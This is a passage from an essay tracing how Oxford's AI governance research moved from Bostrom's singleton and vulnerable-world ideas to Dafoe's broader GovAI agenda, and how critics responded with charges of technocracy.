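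Each perspective suggests a different way to spend money and effort. If a machine might soon gain a decisive strategic advantage, it makes sense to concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it. If the danger is spread over many systems and uses, the field also needs economists, lawyers and specialists in nuclear weapons. Dafoe considered the three perspectives compatible and wanted a broad portfolio because nobody knew which would matter most. GovAI's annual report (2020) cites the essay and lists work on subjects including antitrust law, patents and long-run economic growth.

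The essay also describes "structural" risks, for which no one person is to blame. The combustion engine led to suburban sprawl, tank warfare and climate change, but no engineer could have prevented these harms by being more careful just before they happened. Someone who worries about such risks has less reason to ask who will win a race.

Dafoe had added scenarios without giving up the original one, and his 2022 handbook chapter still contains much of Bostrom's diagnosis. Dafoe writes that rival great powers live in "anarchy", the international relations term for a world with no higher authority to make and enforce laws. He illustrates the danger with a model in which two rivals keep raising their bids until one gives up, and both pay. On average, each pays a third of what the prize is worth. If leaders think the gain from winning the AI race would be as large as the loss from a nuclear war,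 the model implies that they would accept up to a 33% chance of such a war. Dafoe thinks real leaders could do worse, since they may be overconfident or care about winning for its own sake.

The chapter ends with "One World or None", a slogan from the early campaign to control nuclear weapons. Dafoe notes that confident predictions of nuclear apocalypse were wrong, but suggests that the campaigners may have been right that ever more powerful technology and great-power competition can't coexist forever with human flourishing. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2005, although Dafoe also warns that a cure for anarchy could end in global totalitarianism.

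### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom had meanwhile gone back to the case for much stronger central power. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

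Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of 7.6 billion people, that means at least 7,600 attackers. He guesses that halving their number would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because a handful of attackers is enough if the technology is sufficiently destructive.

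The hypothesis states that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
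- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

Some black balls would tempt governments rather than lone attackers, for instance by giving a great advantage to whoever strikes first. Bostrom suggests that a race to superintelligence could be like this, and cites the race model he had helped to build. Other black balls would tempt millions of people to each do a little harm, as with pollution.

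General protection would therefore require both extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance between them. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones and AI scans the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output. For 7.6 billion people, that is about $1.06 trillion a year, which is 0.8% of 2017 world output after adjusting for price differences between countries, but 1.3% at market exchange rates.

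Bostrom doesn't recommend building it. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if true, it gives only one reason for surveillance and global governance, and the strength of that reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is. He also mentions reasons against them, including his old fear of permanent misrule by a world government, and leaves the overall verdict to others.

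The authority Bostrom describes would be narrower than his singleton, since it would need power only over disputes that could devastate civilisation. But it would not have to be legitimate. For the purposes of the hypothesis, he writes, it would be enough in theory if one superpower were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Like conditional stabilization, this requires somebody to have the power before the emergency. Bostrom concedes that a surveillance system kept in reserve would be a step towards "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before it can operate. One published response to the paper warns that expanded surveillance could radicalise people and so increase the number of potential attackers.

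Bostrom says little about how governments might come to accept any of this, which Dafoe's group was studying. The two sides also knew each other's work. Bostrom thanks Dafoe and Ding for comments on the paper, and Flynn and Garfinkel for help with the manuscript. Dafoe thanks Bostrom in the handbook chapter. Their subjects still overlapped, since Bostrom co-wrote the desiderata paper and Dafoe put stabilization and world constitutions in his agenda. A division of labour describes what happened well enough, but there is little evidence that anybody planned it, and neither Bostrom nor Dafoe describes an agreement to divide the subject.

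### The influence of political science

Surveys, case studies and models of conflict are standard tools in political science, and all three became prominent in the Oxford work. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that nearly all the political scientists he had spoken to thought research on AI was important. But the subject fit poorly with some branches of the discipline, because nobody can run an experiment on the future. He advised students to present AI as a case of something familiar, such as technology with both civilian and military uses, so that it "fits within an existing scholarly vocabulary" and sympathetic professors could supervise them.

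This is the most direct evidence that academic habits influenced the choice of questions. Dafoe also advised newcomers to look for the part of the problem that suited their skills instead of the most important part. If everyone follows that advice, a field that recruits pollsters and historians will produce polls and histories, even if they all think world order matters more.

Training can't be the whole explanation, because some of the main figures were interested in AI before they trained in their fields. Dafoe had wanted to study AI since he was an undergraduate, when he was impressed by a graph in a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that projected computing power far beyond that of the human brain. He started a doctorate in science and technology studies in the hope of working on AI, then moved to political science, where his attention shifted to war between great powers. Garfinkel had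 studied physics, mathematics and philosophy, and was already working on AI at FHI when he began a doctorate in international relations. The questions he was working on may have led him to that discipline.

Working with evidence also allowed researchers to correct their answers in a way that singleton theory had not. In 2018 Dafoe said he would largely blame Stalin and the Soviet Union for the failure to control atomic energy. In a study three years later, he and Zaidi found several causes, most of which also involved American choices or the structure of the problem.

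### What officials and donors would accept

There is little evidence that the institute avoided talking about world control to keep the respect of governments and the money of its donors, though a young research centre could plausibly have had that motive. Dafoe, Garfinkel and Bostrom do not give it as a reason in the accounts discussed here, and most of the support for it comes from changes in wording.

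The desiderata paper became more cautious about superintelligence between 2016 and 2018. Early in his talk to machine-learning researchers, Dafoe used a slide to correct the misunderstanding that people who study a technology's risks must think it harmful overall or expect the worst. In the *Journal of International Affairs*, he compared AI to electricity, the internal combustion engine and the microprocessor. A diplomat would find these comparisons easier to accept than the idea of a machine ruling the world.

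Dafoe chose his words with security officials in mind. He told Wiblin and Harris that just talking about an arms race can make one more likely, and he praised a statement by Demis Hassabis for describing the danger without alarming any military. An Oxford institute that openly discussed which power should dominate the world might also have made an arms race more likely. Dafoe did not make this argument, though, so it is a guess about his motives.

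Other facts count against the explanation. The European Research Council, a public funder, supported Bostrom's vulnerable world paper, and the journal *Global Policy* published it with a list of policy implications that included worldwide real-time surveillance. *Superintelligence* had helped persuade the leadership of Open Philanthropy, the largest donor to this work, so they had little reason to object to the subject. The abstract of Dafoe's agenda mentions superhuman capabilities right after it calls AI a general purpose technology. The wish to be heard probably affected the tone of this work more than its questions. Uncertainty about how AI would develop is a better-documented reason for the change, since Dafoe gave it himself.

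### The charge of technocracy

The best-known criticism of this kind of research came partly from inside FHI. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the methods of existential risk studies were not yet good enough and might even increase the danger. Cremer listed FHI as an affiliation, and Kemp had co-written the 2020 paper on whether to centralise AI governance.

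Cremer and Kemp mainly criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism (the hope that technology will improve human beings), a utilitarian wish for as much total value as possible, and the belief that effects on the distant future matter most. On this view, a catastrophe is anything that prevents humanity from reaching a vast and technologically advanced future, even if nobody dies. In the 2024 version of the paper, they object that most people don't share these values, although the field claims to speak for humanity. They also think the approach suits elites who are adding to the risk.

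Cremer and Kemp worry that governments could use such large stakes to justify exceptional measures, a criticism that applies directly to stabilization. They propose separating the ethics of extinction from the study of how catastrophes happen. They also want the field to assess risk with better methods, recruit a wider range of people and make its policy recommendations more democratic.

In a forum post also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer described writing the paper as emotionally draining. She and her co-author had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it and whether funders would then turn against them and their institutions. Cremer called for breaking up the largest funding bodies, protecting whistle-blowers and paying for critical work. The post is evidence that people feared losing money, but it doesn't show that any funder punished them.

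Other evidence about the field's culture is also mostly testimony. Garfinkel thought people had deferred to one another too much about AI risk, and that somebody should have tested the classic arguments harder soon after Bostrom's book came out. The participant who disputed his account of changing views agreed about the deference, and recalled people interpreting short, cryptic remarks at length because an admired figure had supposedly made them. But the same participant described an extreme spread of opinion within FHI, which counts against the idea that everyone there thought alike.

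Defenders of the field have replied that its conclusions don't depend on utilitarianism, because anyone who thinks the future could hold much more of value than the present, and that people ought to protect it, will reach similar ones. Some add that it does no harm if one group dominates a small field, since communities with different ethical views can specialise in different problems. That defence is reasonable for a group that only writes papers, but weaker once the group's members help draft rules for everyone else.

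In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres divide the history of existential risk studies into three waves and describe only the first as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. Bostrom's early work fits that description much better than GovAI's surveys and legal studies do. People can care about nuclear war or a dictator with autonomous weapons without wanting a posthuman future.

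The charge of technocracy is harder for GovAI to answer. In the 2020 essay, Dafoe estimated that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than its findings, such as training experts, giving them prestige and placing them where decision-makers will trust them. That is a plan for influence through well-placed advisers. Dafoe responded to the worry about narrowness by saying the field should be like a metropolis, with links to many other communities. More disciplines would bring in more kinds of expertise, but they wouldn't give the public any control. GovAI also surveyed Americans about their views, but advisers can use the results or ignore them.

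### The world after superintelligence

Another criticism is that the programme divided Bostrom's question into manageable parts and lost sight of the hardest one. If superintelligence arrives, somebody or something may hold more power than any government ever has, and people will need to decide who or what should hold it and how to correct the holder. Ideal governance was the least developed part of the 2018 agenda. *The Windfall Clause* largely left out the question of control. GovAI's later work on chips and licences mostly concerns the period before anyone has such power.

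The field's breadth may have made the neglect easier. One reader of Dafoe's 2020 essay asked why a single field should include both people managing a crash project to build superintelligence and people designing policies to protect equality. Another reader replied that the two groups needed overlapping expertise and that it was too early to specialise.

Dafoe still addressed the question in the same essay, calling it "constitution design", meaning how a developer should set up control over a superintelligence and share what it produces. But he argued that any plan written many years ahead was almost certain to fail, because it would depend on technical and political details that nobody could foresee. The outcome of the attempt to control atomic energy, for example, had depended on spies, personalities and disputes over Eastern Europe. He still thought planning was worthwhile, because it would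 prepare people to write a good plan when the time came.

The atomic case partly supports him. Oppenheimer's group finished its proposal within eight months of the first nuclear test, which would have been impossible without experts who already understood the subject. But earlier study might have exposed the group's mistake about denaturing nuclear fuel. The argument for waiting has also weakened since 2020 as AI has advanced. In late 2026, Britain's prime minister is warning that AI may soon improve itself.

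Garfinkel gives a reason to think the neglect could be harmful. Leaving aside how hard each task is, he thinks improving humanity's future probably matters more than preventing extinction, because a mediocre future could be so much worse than the best one. But he also explains why it may be hard to shape the future in advance. Before farming spread, no group could have decided how it would change the world, since any that refused to farm risked losing out to those that did. AI might be different if one community became much more powerful than all the others, or if AI made institutions last longer. If so, a lasting constitution would be easiest to establish when one party was already dominant, which is the situation Bostrom's critics fear most.

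In recent work, Rost addresses the problem most directly by setting out conditions for a superintelligent AI's authority over people, but he doesn't design an institution that would meet them. Bostrom's 2025 proposal for publicly owned shares in AI companies relies on governments to keep setting the rules, which they can do only while they remain stronger than the companies.

The halt in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would give people time to work on a constitution, but they would still need one before ending the halt. The studies GovAI planned for 2026 may show who is likely to end up with the power, which Rost's conditions can't do, but the studies won't settle who should have it.
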